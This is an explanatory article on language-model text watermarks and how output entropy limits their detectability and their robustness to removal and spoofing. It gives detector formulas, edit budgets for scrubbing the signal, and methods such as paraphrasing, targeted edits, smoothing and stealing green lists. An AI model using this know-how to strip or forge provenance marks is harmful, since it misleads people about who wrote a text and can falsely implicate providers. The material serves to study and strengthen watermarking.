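# How output entropy affects the robustness of language model watermarks against removal and spoofing

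## Watermarks, attacks and measures of entropy

A text watermark is a statistical signal that the operator of a language model hides from readers in the model's choice of words. Anyone with the operator's secret key can compute a score from the text alone and use it to judge whether the model wrote the text. The operator does not have to retrain the model, store its outputs or run it again to check a text. Uses include catching plagiarism, tracing propaganda and meeting legal duties to mark machine-written text, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act.

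Several large providers now watermark text. Google built SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbot after a live trial of about 20 million responses, in which user ratings of watermarked and ordinary text differed by no more than a few hundredths of a percentage point (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 support marking at launch. OpenAI offered a text watermark to API customers in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector flags about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages (the true positive rate) at a target of 1% of unwatermarked passages flagged by mistake (the false positive rate).

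All of these schemes need the model to have more than one plausible continuation. If there is only one, adding a signal would make the text wrong or odd. Entropy measures how much choice the model has. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, gives the limiting case, in which there is no entropy and a watermark that leaves the model's output distribution unchanged is impossible.

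### How a language model chooses its next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary that typically holds 50,000 or more. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far and computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

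p(v) = exp(l(v)) / Σ exp(l(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

The result is the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from it, appends the token to the text and repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

Operators can reshape the distribution before the model samples a token. The best-known setting is the temperature, a number that the software divides every logit by before applying softmax. If there are only two tokens and their logits differ by 2, the more likely one has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1, 0.98 at temperature 0.5 and 0.73 at temperature 2. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the choice involves no randomness. SynthID-Text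 acts after these adjustments, so it can use only the entropy that remains.

Ordinary sampling uses random numbers and then discards them. A watermark replaces them with pseudorandom numbers, which look random but can be regenerated exactly from a seed. The seed comes from a hash (a scrambling function) of the secret key and the few tokens before each position. The detector has the key and the text, so it can regenerate the numbers and check whether the chosen tokens fit them better than expected by chance. Three schemes recur in research on robustness, and they differ in how the pseudorandom numbers affect the choice of token.

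### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that changes the token probabilities. At each position, the seed randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list, containing the rest. The software adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and samples as usual. The lists change from position to position, so no token is green everywhere.

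The effect depends on the green mass, meaning the total probability that the unwatermarked model gives to green tokens at that position. If the green mass is G, the bias raises it to

G·exp(δ) / (1 + G·(exp(δ) − 1)).

With δ = 2 and half of the probability on green tokens, the chance of a green choice rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a harder rule that banned red tokens. This made detection very easy but ruined predictable text, because "Obama" could be banned after "Barack". Under the softer rule, a nearly certain token has a logit so far above the others that a moderate δ does not displace it.

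The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should land on green for a share γ of the tokens, give or take chance, so for a text of T tokens the detector computes

z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

For unwatermarked text, z roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold determines the false positive rate. An operator who flags only texts with z above 4 will wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text needs at least 129 green tokens to be flagged, compared with the 100 expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.25 in which 28 of 36 tokens are green. Only 9 would be expected by chance, and a count as high as 28 would occur by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion.

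Adding δ shifts probability toward green tokens. Averaging over all possible keys does not fully undo this shift, because likely tokens lose more probability when they are red than they gain when they are green. The green-list watermark is therefore called distortionary.

### The Gumbel watermark

The second scheme controls how each token is drawn without changing the probabilities. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, first described it publicly in November 2022. He said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had already built a prototype, and that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

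*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for choosing each token. The seed assigns every token v in the vocabulary a pseudorandom number R(v) between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest value of R(v) raised to the power 1/p(v), where p(v) is the model's probability for that token. Suppose one token has p = 0.7 and R = 0.4, while another has p = 0.3 and R = 0.8. Their values are 0.27 and 0.48, so the software picks the second token, because its higher R outweighs its lower probability.

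Over many keys, the scheme still chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Picking the largest R(v)^(1/p(v)) is the same as picking the smallest −ln R(v) / p(v), which is an exponential waiting time with rate p(v). When such waiting times are independent, the chance that v comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are probabilities and sum to 1, so v is chosen with probability p(v). A scheme is called distortion-free if, averaged over secret keys, it leaves the model's output distribution unchanged in this way. The guarantee covers only a single token. For any one key the choice is fixed, so the plain Gumbel scheme returns the same answer every time a user repeats a prompt.

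To detect the watermark, the software looks up the number R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). The selection rule favors high values of R, which make this term large. In unwatermarked text, the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, each term averages 1, and the total over T tokens follows a gamma distribution with shape T. The operator can therefore calculate an exact threshold for any false positive rate. For 200 tokens and a rate of 1%, the threshold is about 234, compared with an expected total of 200 for unwatermarked text.

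### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text also controls the draw, through a knockout tournament. In a three-layer example from Dathathri and colleagues, the software samples 2³ = 8 candidates from the next-token distribution, and the same token may appear more than once. The seed gives every token a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1, called a g-value, for each layer. The first layer pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher first-layer score from each pair, breaking ties at random. The four winners enter the second layer, which uses the second set of scores, and the remaining two enter the third. The winner of the third layer becomes the next token.

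In practice Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 layers. A literal tournament would need more than a billion candidates per token, so implementations calculate the winner's distribution directly. The formula for one layer appears in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026). If r is the total probability of tokens that score 1 in that layer, each token's probability p becomes

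p · (1 + g − r),

where g is the token's own score. Take four equally likely tokens, two of which score 1. Then r = 0.5, and the two lucky tokens rise from 0.25 to 0.375 each while the others fall to 0.125. The next layer starts from these new probabilities and uses fresh scores. Since g and r both average one half over random keys, the factor averages 1, and the two-competitor tournament is distortion-free for a single token. An operator who wants a stronger signal can put more than two competitors into each match, at the price of distorting the distribution.

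The detector averages the text's g-values over all token positions and layers. Without a watermark, each g-value is like a fair coin flip, so the number of ones follows a binomial distribution. A 200-token text with 30 layers gives 6,000 flips whose expected average is 0.5, and a detection threshold of roughly 0.515 keeps false positives to 1%. Operators can also train a more elaborate detector. The one in Google's *SynthID* documentation has two thresholds and returns "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain".

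All three calculations treat the pseudorandom numbers at different positions as independent. This is an idealization, because the seeds come from the text and texts contain repetition.

### Context width

The context width is the number of preceding tokens used to compute the seed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use one token in their basic scheme, Lattimore gives three as an example for the Gumbel watermark, and Dathathri and colleagues use four.

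With a context width of 1, the secret rule is the same whenever the previous word is the same. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the full name appears, and a human-written article about Barack Obama could contain enough green tokens to trigger a false alarm. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once, or widening the context so that exact repeats become rare. Repetition can also cause problems during generation under the Gumbel watermark, because a repeated context produces the same pseudorandom numbers and the text can fall into a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by switching the watermark off whenever a context has already occurred in the response.

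The width also determines how many secret green lists there are for an outsider to learn. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 different lists at width 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ at width 4. But a wider context makes the signal more fragile. Replacing one token changes its own score and the seeds of every later position whose context includes it, so a single edit at width H can disturb H + 1 positions, or two at width 1 and five at width 4. Google's documentation describes the same trade-off for its n-gram length, which counts the context plus the token itself. Larger values make the watermark more detectable but more brittle, and Google recommends 5 as a default.

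### Removal, spoofing and stealing

Attackers can try to remove a watermark or spoof it. Removal, or scrubbing, changes watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it, which lets someone pass off machine-written text as human. Spoofing, or forging, produces text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model, for example to make a company appear responsible for something its model never wrote. A watermark that is hard to remove is not necessarily hard to spoof.

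Stealing a watermark means estimating its secret rule, such as which tokens are green after a given word, from the model's outputs. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing attacks, treats stealing as a preparatory step. An attacker can use a stolen green list for removal, by replacing green tokens in existing text, or for spoofing, by choosing green tokens in new text. Most of the spoofing covered in *MarkSec* begins with stealing. Removal does not require it, because an attacker can have another program rewrite the text. Aaronson conceded in 2022 that paraphrasing by a second AI would defeat his scheme, though he expected it to survive a few inserted or deleted words.

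An attacker's options depend heavily on what they can see. Li and colleagues assume throughout that the model's parameters and the key stay secret. An attacker who has only the watermarked text can paraphrase it with a standard tool such as DIPPER. Someone who collects many watermarked texts can compare their word frequencies with those of a reference model and look for tokens that appear too often after particular contexts. The reference model is unwatermarked and often much smaller. An attacker who can choose the prompts doesn't have to wait for informative contexts to come up by chance.

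Some services also return token probabilities or logits, which show an attacker how uncertain the model was at each position. If the watermarking scheme alters the probabilities, they also directly reveal its effect on each token. Without them, the attacker has to estimate the model's uncertainty, though a much smaller model may be enough to do this for some purposes. *Watermark Smoothing Attacks in Language Models* (Chang, Hassani and Shokri, 2024) used a reference model with 125 million parameters to attack models of the same family with 1.3 to 30 billion.

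An attacker with access to the detector can test an edited or forged text before using it and keep trying until the verdict changes. Google lists three ways to run a detector: keeping it private, offering it through an interface without releasing it, or publishing it. Google keeps the detector for its own hosted text private. In the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* (2026), Google staff confirmed that text from the Gemini API carries the watermark and that the public has no tool for checking it. The detector Google has released works only for people who run a model themselves with their own keys. Keeping a detector private slows attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from verifying a text.

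### Measuring entropy

Shannon entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and log n when n tokens are equally likely.

Research on watermark removal often uses confidence instead, the sum of the squared probabilities. Chang and colleagues note that it ranges from 1 divided by the vocabulary size, when every token is equally likely, to 1, when a single token has all the probability. Confidence is also the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. This matters for a tournament because a match between two copies of the same token has no effect on which token is chosen. The negative logarithm of confidence is called collision entropy, which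 *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) cites from the supplement to the SynthID-Text paper. The crudest measure is the probability of the most likely token.

The table compares a flat distribution over four tokens with a peaked one that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each.

| Measure | Flat (four tokens at 0.25) | Peaked (0.97 and three at 0.01) |
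|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Top token's probability | 0.25 | 0.97 |

For the peaked case, the top token contributes 0.97 × 0.044 = 0.043 bits to the Shannon entropy and the three others contribute 0.066 bits each, so more than four fifths of the entropy comes from tokens that the model almost never picks. If the remaining 0.03 of probability is spread over 300 tokens instead of three, the Shannon entropy rises from 0.24 to 0.44 bits, while confidence stays at 0.94 and the top probability at 0.97. Because distributions that match on one measure can differ on another, applying a result stated for one measure to another requires a calculation.

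The ratio between the measures is fairly steady on real text. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) reports entropy rates for three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their Shannon entropy rates ranged from 2.34 to 3.80 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among about 10 to 45 equally likely tokens. In each model, the Shannon entropy rate was about 1.6 times the collision entropy rate.

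Empirical entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text it produced. It therefore depends on what the model actually wrote, whereas the measures above describe what it could have written. The theoretical paper *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) defines it for whole responses and for stretches within them, and *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same definition in bits. In the peaked example, the usual token has an empirical entropy of 0.04 bits and each rare token has 6.64 bits. The average of these values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is the Shannon entropy of 0.24 bits.

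The logarithms add up over a longer text. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) uses this to define the entropy of a response as the sum of its average next-token entropies. A hundred positions with the peaked distribution have a total Shannon entropy of about 24 bits, but if the model picks the top token every time, the response has an empirical entropy of 4.4 bits. A hundred flat positions give 200 bits whichever tokens the model picks.

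The entropy of a model's output depends first on the request. In a story about a lighthouse, dozens of verbs could plausibly follow "The keeper", and each opens up further choices. When a user asks for the capital of France, almost all of the probability is on "Paris". Code is often closer to the second case. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the examples of a loop that sums an array and the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog. After the first few tokens of either, the rest is nearly forced. A human would write the same characters, so the text holds little evidence of its origin, and pushing the model toward other tokens would break the program or misquote the saying. In their experiments, the texts that escaped detection were typically passages that the model had memorized from human writing.

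Google DeepMind (2024) similarly tells SynthID users that the watermark works best on long, varied output such as essays and scripts, and less well on factual prompts. A lower temperature or a tighter top-k setting reduces entropy for every prompt, and entropy also tends to be lower in larger models and models trained on human feedback. Entropy varies within a single answer too. An essay may contain a quotation, a date and several proper names, where the wording is nearly forced, between sentences that the model could have phrased in many ways. The detector can still flag the essay if those freer sentences supply enough signal.

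## How entropy sets the watermark's strength and the number of edits it survives

A detector adds up a small amount of evidence from each token, and the entropy at each position limits that amount. The calculation is simplest for the green-list watermark, whose detector only counts green tokens.

### The gain at one position

The bias δ raises the green mass from G to G·exp(δ) / (1 + G·(exp(δ) − 1)). Subtracting G leaves the gain, which is the extra chance of a green token that the watermark creates at that position:

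gain = (exp(δ) − 1) · G(1 − G) / (1 + (exp(δ) − 1) · G).

Chang and colleagues derive this expression and use it as the token's contribution to the detection score. The factor G(1 − G) makes the gain fall to zero as the green mass G approaches 0 or 1. The bias moves probability from red tokens to green ones, so it has no effect when every plausible token is the same color. With δ = 2, the gain is 0.38 at G = 0.5 and peaks at 0.46 when G is about 0.27.

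G itself depends on which tokens happen to be green. Each token has a chance γ of landing on the green list, and if it does, it adds its probability p(v) to G. The mean of G over random lists is therefore γ. Each token contributes p(v)²·γ(1 − γ) to the variance, and in a large vocabulary the tokens' colors are almost independent, so the contributions simply add up:

variance of G = γ(1 − γ) · Σ p(v)² = γ(1 − γ) · confidence.

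The model's certainty affects the gain through the spread of G across lists. With γ = 0.5 and a thousand equally likely tokens, confidence is 0.001 and G has a standard deviation of only 0.016, so G is close to 0.5 and the gain is close to 0.38 for nearly every list. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the standard deviation is about 0.5. G is about 0.995 if that token is green, for a gain of 0.004, and about 0.005 if it is red, for a gain of 0.031. The average gain is 0.018.

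The table gives the average gain for several distributions, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The last two columns assume that every position in the text has the same kind of distribution.

| Next-token distribution | Confidence | Average gain | Expected z after 200 tokens | Tokens for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of equally likely tokens | about 0 | 0.38 | 10.8 | 28 |
| Four equally likely tokens | 0.25 | 0.31 | 8.8 | 42 |
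| Two equally likely tokens | 0.50 | 0.19 | 5.4 | 110 |
| One token at 0.90, many rare ones | 0.81 | 0.14 | 3.9 | 215 |
| One token at 0.99, many rare ones | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.5 | about 13,000 |

A choice among four tokens yields four fifths of the maximum. An even choice between two yields only half, because half of the time both tokens have the same color and the bias cannot favor one over the other. The steep drop is at the bottom of the table, where one token has nearly all the probability.

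For a small bias, the average gain simplifies to δ·γ(1 − γ)·(1 − confidence). In tournament sampling, the average gain is also proportional to 1 − confidence, with no approximation needed. Chang and colleagues show that one tournament layer adds G(1 − G) to the expected score, where G is now the total probability of tokens that score 1. Averaged over random scores, this is (1 − confidence)/4, because a match can raise the score only if its two candidates are different tokens. Each layer also concentrates the distribution a little, so the next layer adds less to the expected score. With four equally likely tokens, for example, one layer raises confidence from 0.25 to about 0.30 on average. Sander and colleagues therefore give early layers more weight when they score SynthID-Text.

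### From single positions to a whole text

The expected z of a text is the sum of its gains divided by √(Tγ(1 − γ)), the standard deviation of the green count in unwatermarked text. If 100 positions in a 200-token text have nearly flat next-token distributions and the other 100 each have a token with probability 0.99, the expected surplus is about 40 green tokens and z is about 5.6.

The nearly certain positions dilute the signal, contributing only 4% of the surplus, and they account for about 70% of the remaining randomness in the count because each is green or red with nearly equal probability. With that randomness included, roughly 97% of such texts would exceed a threshold of 4. A text's expected z grows with the square root of its length, so a text with half the average gain has to be four times as long to reach the same z.

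Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of green tokens in terms of a measure they call spike entropy:

S = Σ p(v) / (1 + m·p(v)), with m = (1 − γ)(exp(δ) − 1) / (1 + γ(exp(δ) − 1)).

The denominator hardly affects a rare token but discounts a likely one, so S falls when the distribution has a spike. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is 0.76, and S runs from 0.57 for a certain outcome to nearly 1 for a flat distribution over a large vocabulary. If S averages S* over a text of T tokens, the expected number of green tokens is at least

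T · S* · γ·exp(δ) / (1 + γ(exp(δ) − 1)),

which is 0.88·T·S* for these settings. The bound gives chance level, T/2, when every token is certain and 0.88·T when every distribution is flat. To prove it, they take one token at a time, place it on the green list and draw the rest of the list at random. They then replace the other tokens' probabilities with their average. By a convexity argument, this replacement can only lower the chance of choosing the token, so the result is a safe minimum.

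"A Watermark for Large Language Models" compared the bound with about 500 continuations of news-style web text, each about 200 tokens long, generated by OPT-1.3B. The average spike entropy was 0.807, roughly what three equally likely tokens would give. At that entropy, the bound guarantees an average of at least 142.2 green tokens per text. The texts averaged 159.5, which corresponds to a z-score of 8.4.

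If every text had had the same expected count of 159.5 green tokens, chance would have pushed only about 5 in 10 million below the detection threshold of z = 4. Instead, 1.6% fell below it, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to low entropy. Their detector caught every text in the top three quarters by spike entropy. One of the texts it missed was a sports report that the model had reproduced nearly word for word, with a spike entropy of 0.58, almost the minimum, and a z of −1.1. A detection rate therefore depends on the mix of texts used to measure it.

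### The Gumbel watermark

Each token adds −ln(1 − R) to the Gumbel detector's score, which averages 1 per token in unwatermarked text. Sander and colleagues show that in watermarked text, a token that had probability p adds exactly the harmonic number of 1/p on average. When 1/p is a whole number n, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. A token chosen from two equally likely ones adds 1.5 on average, one from four adds 2.08, and one from a hundred adds 5.19. A token that was certain adds 1 on average, the same as in unwatermarked text.

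From this they derive a lower bound on the expected total score of a watermarked text:

expected score ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1) · H(T),

where H(T) is the sum of −p·ln p over the tokens that the model actually chose, and π²/6 − 1 is about 0.645. The bound is loose for rare tokens, because −p·ln p shrinks toward zero as p falls, while the harmonic number keeps growing. Averaging the harmonic numbers over all the tokens that the model could have chosen gives a stronger statement in terms of Shannon entropy. Every nat of Shannon entropy adds at least 0.645 to the expected score.

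For the peaked distribution from the previous section, with one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01, the average score is 1.145. Almost nine tenths of the excess over 1 comes from the three rare tokens, although the model picks them only 3% of the time. A 200-token text of such positions has an expected total of 229, just short of the 234 that a 1% false positive rate requires, so the detector would miss more than half of these texts.

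These numbers explain a result of Aaronson's that Lattimore restates. Detection succeeds with high probability once the text length reaches the order of

log(1/f) / H̄²,

where f is the false positive rate and H̄ is the average Shannon entropy per token. The excess score grows in proportion to T·H̄, while chance variation grows with √T, and the first overtakes the second once T is proportional to 1/H̄². Using the factor of 0.645 and a 1% false positive rate, about 325 tokens bring the expected score up to the threshold if the average entropy is 0.2 nats. At 0.1 nats it takes about 1,300.

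Lattimore asked whether so steep a penalty is necessary and proved that no distortion-free scheme of this kind can detect a text shorter than log(1/(4f))/H̄ tokens while keeping both error rates at or below f, even if the detector knows the model. For f = 1% and an entropy of 0.1 nats per token, this minimum is only 32 tokens. The standard detector needs more than the minimum partly because of how it scores rare tokens. When the Gumbel scheme picks a token with a probability of 0.01, R is typically around 0.99. This value gets about 4.6 points under the standard logarithmic score and 10 under Lattimore's alternative, which is based on 1/√(1 − R) with a cap on extreme values.

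Suppose that at every position the model picks its most likely token with probability 1 − β, where β is small. Lattimore's test then requires a text length proportional to 1/β, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving β roughly doubles the length instead of nearly quadrupling it. He also argues that a detector cannot achieve this by simply adding up scores whose extreme values are as rare as those of the Gumbel or SynthID-Text detectors.

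The improvement does not extend to all low-entropy text. If most tokens are certain and a share β are even choices between two options, the required length still grows as 1/β². Lattimore's lower bound shows that a detector without access to the model cannot do substantially better, provided the distributions at different positions are independent and no token is favored in advance. A detector that could identify the even choices would need a length of only about 1/β. Average entropy alone therefore doesn't determine how long a text must be, because the same average can come from many slightly uncertain positions or a few even choices.

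So far the advantage is theoretical. In brief tests, Lattimore found that the new detector did better on artificial distributions designed to suit it but slightly worse on real language.

### How many edits the signal survives

The distance between a text's z and the threshold is its margin against editing. An edit by someone who doesn't know the green lists replaces a score with a random one, which is green with probability γ and on average contributes nothing to the surplus. If edits spoil a share s of the scores, z falls on average to (1 − s) times its original value. The text drops to a threshold of 4 when

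s = 1 − 4/z.

This is 63% of the scores for the flat 200-token text with a z of 10.8, and 29% for the text in which only half of the positions are open. The number of edits also depends on the context width, because one edit at width H spoils up to H + 1 scores. The table assumes the edits are far enough apart that no two spoil the same score.

| 200-token text | z before editing | Scores to spoil | Edits at width 0 | Edits at width 1 | Edits at width 4 |
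|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions nearly flat | 10.8 | 126 | 126 | 63 | 26 |
| Half nearly flat, half at 0.99 | 5.6 | 58 | 58 | 29 | 12 |

Changing 6% of the tokens is thus enough to hide the watermark in the mixed text at width 4, while the watermark in the flat text at width 1 survives until nearly a third of the tokens are changed. Random edits are somewhat less efficient because some of them spoil the same scores as others. At width 1, random edits must change about 39% of the tokens to bring the flat text down to the threshold and about 16% for the mixed text. At width 4, the figures are 18% and 7%.

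The number of edits a watermark survives depends as much on the detection threshold as on the entropy. An operator willing to accept a 1% false positive rate could lower the threshold from 4 to 2.33, and an editor would then have to spoil 117 scores in the mixed text instead of 58.

A width of 0 in the table means a single green list that never changes. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proposed this design and proved that it withstands twice as many edits as the scheme with a width of 1. The design also survives shuffling the words and a trick in which the user has the model write a filler symbol after every word, then deletes the symbols. That trick changes every context, so it destroys a context-dependent watermark's signal however much entropy the text has. But a fixed list is easier for an outsider to learn. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge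 this and argue that robustness should take priority, with the operator replacing the list from time to time.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a width of 2 or 3 for the ordinary rule. They also describe a variant in which a token's color depends on the token itself and just one of the preceding h tokens, chosen pseudorandomly. Changing a token then affects each of the next h colors with probability 1/h, so it affects one later color on average, however large h is.

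An editor who knows the red and green lists can weaken the watermark more with each edit by choosing words that make tokens red, rather than leaving their colors to chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green. At width 1, 200 perfectly chosen edits create at most 400 red tokens, which still leaves z at 6.3 or higher. Without knowledge of the lists, the same number of edits creates about 200 red tokens and leaves z near 19. Even with full knowledge, an editor has to change roughly a quarter of the tokens to hide the watermark in a long text like this.

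An editor who knows where the model was uncertain can also remove the watermark by spoiling fewer scores. In the mixed text, concentrating on those positions reduces the number from 58 to 31. The smoothing attack of Chang and colleagues exploits this weakness.

To test blind editing, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used T5-Large, a language model that can fill in missing words, to replace randomly chosen words in the OPT-1.3B texts. They set the context width to 1 and the threshold to 4.

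| Share of words replaced | Texts still flagged, ordinary sampling | Texts still flagged, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| 30% | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| 50% | 9.4% | 46.4% |
| 70% | 3.9% | 29.9% |

Beam search tracks several candidate texts and selects the most probable one under the biased model. This produces more green tokens and a larger margin above the detection threshold. For ordinary sampling, the simple rule predicts an average z of 6.8 after 10% of the tokens change and 4.1 after 30%. The measured detection rates are lower than these averages suggest, probably because the texts with little entropy started close to the threshold and fell below it first. The edits also harmed the writing. Replacing 30% of the words tripled the texts' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

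Zhao and colleagues point out a limit of guarantees stated in edits. Another language model can paraphrase a passage with little effort, and this may change nearly every token while keeping the meaning. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) proves a stronger cryptographic guarantee against a constant fraction of insertions, substitutions and deletions, but the same limit applies to it.

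### Why signal and distortion come from the same tokens

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The green-list bias multiplies the probability of every green token by the same factor above 1 and that of every red token by the same factor below 1, so the probability it moves is exactly the increase in green mass, which is the gain. The signal at each position therefore equals the distortion. This is also true of one layer of a tournament with two competitors per match.

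Distortion-free schemes avoid this only on average over keys. Under any single key, the plain Gumbel scheme always chooses the same token in a given context, so its distance from the model's distribution is 1 minus that token's probability. Averaged over keys, this distance is 1 − confidence. It is 0.75 for four equally likely tokens and about 0.02 when one token has probability 0.99. The distance is largest where many tokens are plausible, which is also where expected scores are highest.

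Chang and colleagues observed this pattern in OPT-1.3B for the green-list, Gumbel and tournament watermarks. They estimated the distances by comparing samples of 100 tokens, which exaggerates the distances for spread-out distributions because two small samples from the same flat distribution share few tokens. The formulas above give the same pattern without sampling. Chang and colleagues also conclude that a watermark cannot combine high detectability with high text quality, but this does not follow from total variation distance alone. If a thousand words fit equally well, steering the model toward half of them moves a lot of probability without making the text worse.

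Kirchenbauer and colleagues show that the green-list bias doesn't raise perplexity when the distribution is uniform, because every token is equally good, or when one token is certain. It raises perplexity between these extremes. Suppose the better of two words has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If only the worse word is green, a bias of 2 cuts the better word's probability to 0.35. Averaged over all lists, the better word's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

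In their test on trivia questions, the watermark lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 37.4% to 33.6% for the model FLAN-UL2 and from 29.6% to 25.9% for BLOOMZ. The average z was below 0.5 for both, so the watermark harmed some answers without making them detectable. The test was deliberately harsh, with answers of only 5 to 10 tokens and no credit for a different wording. It still shows that the bias can cause a mistake even at a position too predictable to carry much signal.

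Raising δ strengthens the signal but makes such mistakes more common. In the OPT-1.3B experiments, the detector identified 76.7% of texts at δ = 1, 98.4% at δ = 2 and 99.6% at δ = 5. At a position where one token has probability 0.99, raising δ from 2 to 5 increases the average gain from 0.018 to 0.21, enough to make even highly predictable text detectable. But if that token is red, its probability drops to 0.57. Across all positions with a 0.99 token, red or green, the model would choose a different token more than a fifth of the time, which would ruin a computer program or a quotation.

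Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, put a price on detectability using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the watermarked distribution departs from the original in nats per token. If G is close to γ, the divergence is

δγ′ − ln(1 + γ(exp(δ) − 1)),

where γ′ is the raised chance of a green token. For γ = 0.5 it is 0.33 nats at δ = 2 and 0.11 at δ = 1. The length at which z is expected to reach 4 goes the other way, from 28 tokens to 75. For small biases, this length is about 8 divided by the divergence. It is an instance of a general rule that *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* cites from earlier work, by which the number of tokens needed for detection is inversely proportional to the distortion allowed per token.

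The formula of Wang and colleagues is useful for setting γ and δ, but it assumes that probability is spread over so much of the vocabulary that G hardly varies. They report that it closely matches the green-token rates in their experiments. For δ = 2 it predicts that 88% of tokens will be green, but in the OPT-1.3B texts of Kirchenbauer and colleagues only 80% were. The lower rate reduces z from 10.8 to 8.4. The shortfall would be larger for code or factual answers, and an operator who relied on the formula would overestimate both the detection rate and the number of edits the watermark survives.

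Distortion-free schemes have a similar trade-off between signal and variety. To stop the Gumbel scheme from repeating the same answer to the same prompt, Sander and colleagues switch at random between two keys, and their detector combines the scores from both. Using each key half of the time doubles the text length needed for the same statistical confidence. Using the second key for only 10% of tokens preserves about 90% of the original z, but the answers vary less.

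## How much entropy provably robust watermarks need

The schemes described so far either shift the model's probabilities or repeat themselves under a fixed key. Cryptographers have tried to design watermarks that nobody can notice without the key and that provably survive editing. Every such proof requires the text to have a minimum amount of entropy.

Suppose a prompt has only one possible answer. If the watermarked model answers differently, anyone who knows the original model can notice the change. If it gives the same answer, the text does not depend on the operator's key. A sound detector will then almost always miss it, because soundness means that for any fixed text, almost no key leads the detector to flag it.

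*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows that the problem extends to answers that are likely but not certain. For example, an answer that the model gives one time in eight has an empirical entropy of 3 bits. The watermarked model has to give it about as often, or a user who repeats the prompt will notice. But the answer is a fixed text, so a sound detector misses it under almost every key, and the watermark fails on one response in eight. An answer can reliably carry the watermark only if it is so improbable that no feasible number of queries would reveal a change in its frequency.

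The guarantees depend on the empirical entropy of the response the model actually gave, not on its average entropy. For example, a model might refuse a request with a fixed sentence half the time and otherwise write a story with 1,000 bits of entropy. Its average entropy is 501 bits, but the refusal has only 1 bit and cannot carry a watermark.

### The Zero and One text

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass) uses a simple example to show that one bit of entropy per token limits how robust a watermark can be. A user asks for 2L tokens, and the model makes each one "Zero" or "One" with equal probability, so all 2^(2L) possible texts are equally likely.

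An editor who may change L tokens can turn the watermarked text into any text that differs from it in at most L places. This includes at least half of all possible texts, because whenever a text differs in more than L places, swapping every Zero and One in it gives a text that differs in fewer. For a 200-token text with L = 100, the share is 53%. The watermark survives every such edit only if the detector flags all of these texts. But then the detector also flags more than half of all sequences of 200 coin flips written down without using the model, so it isn't sound.

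The editor can simply change every copy of the rarer word into the more common one, which takes at most L edits and leaves 200 identical words. Only two such texts exist, and both are fixed in advance, so a sound detector will almost never flag either.

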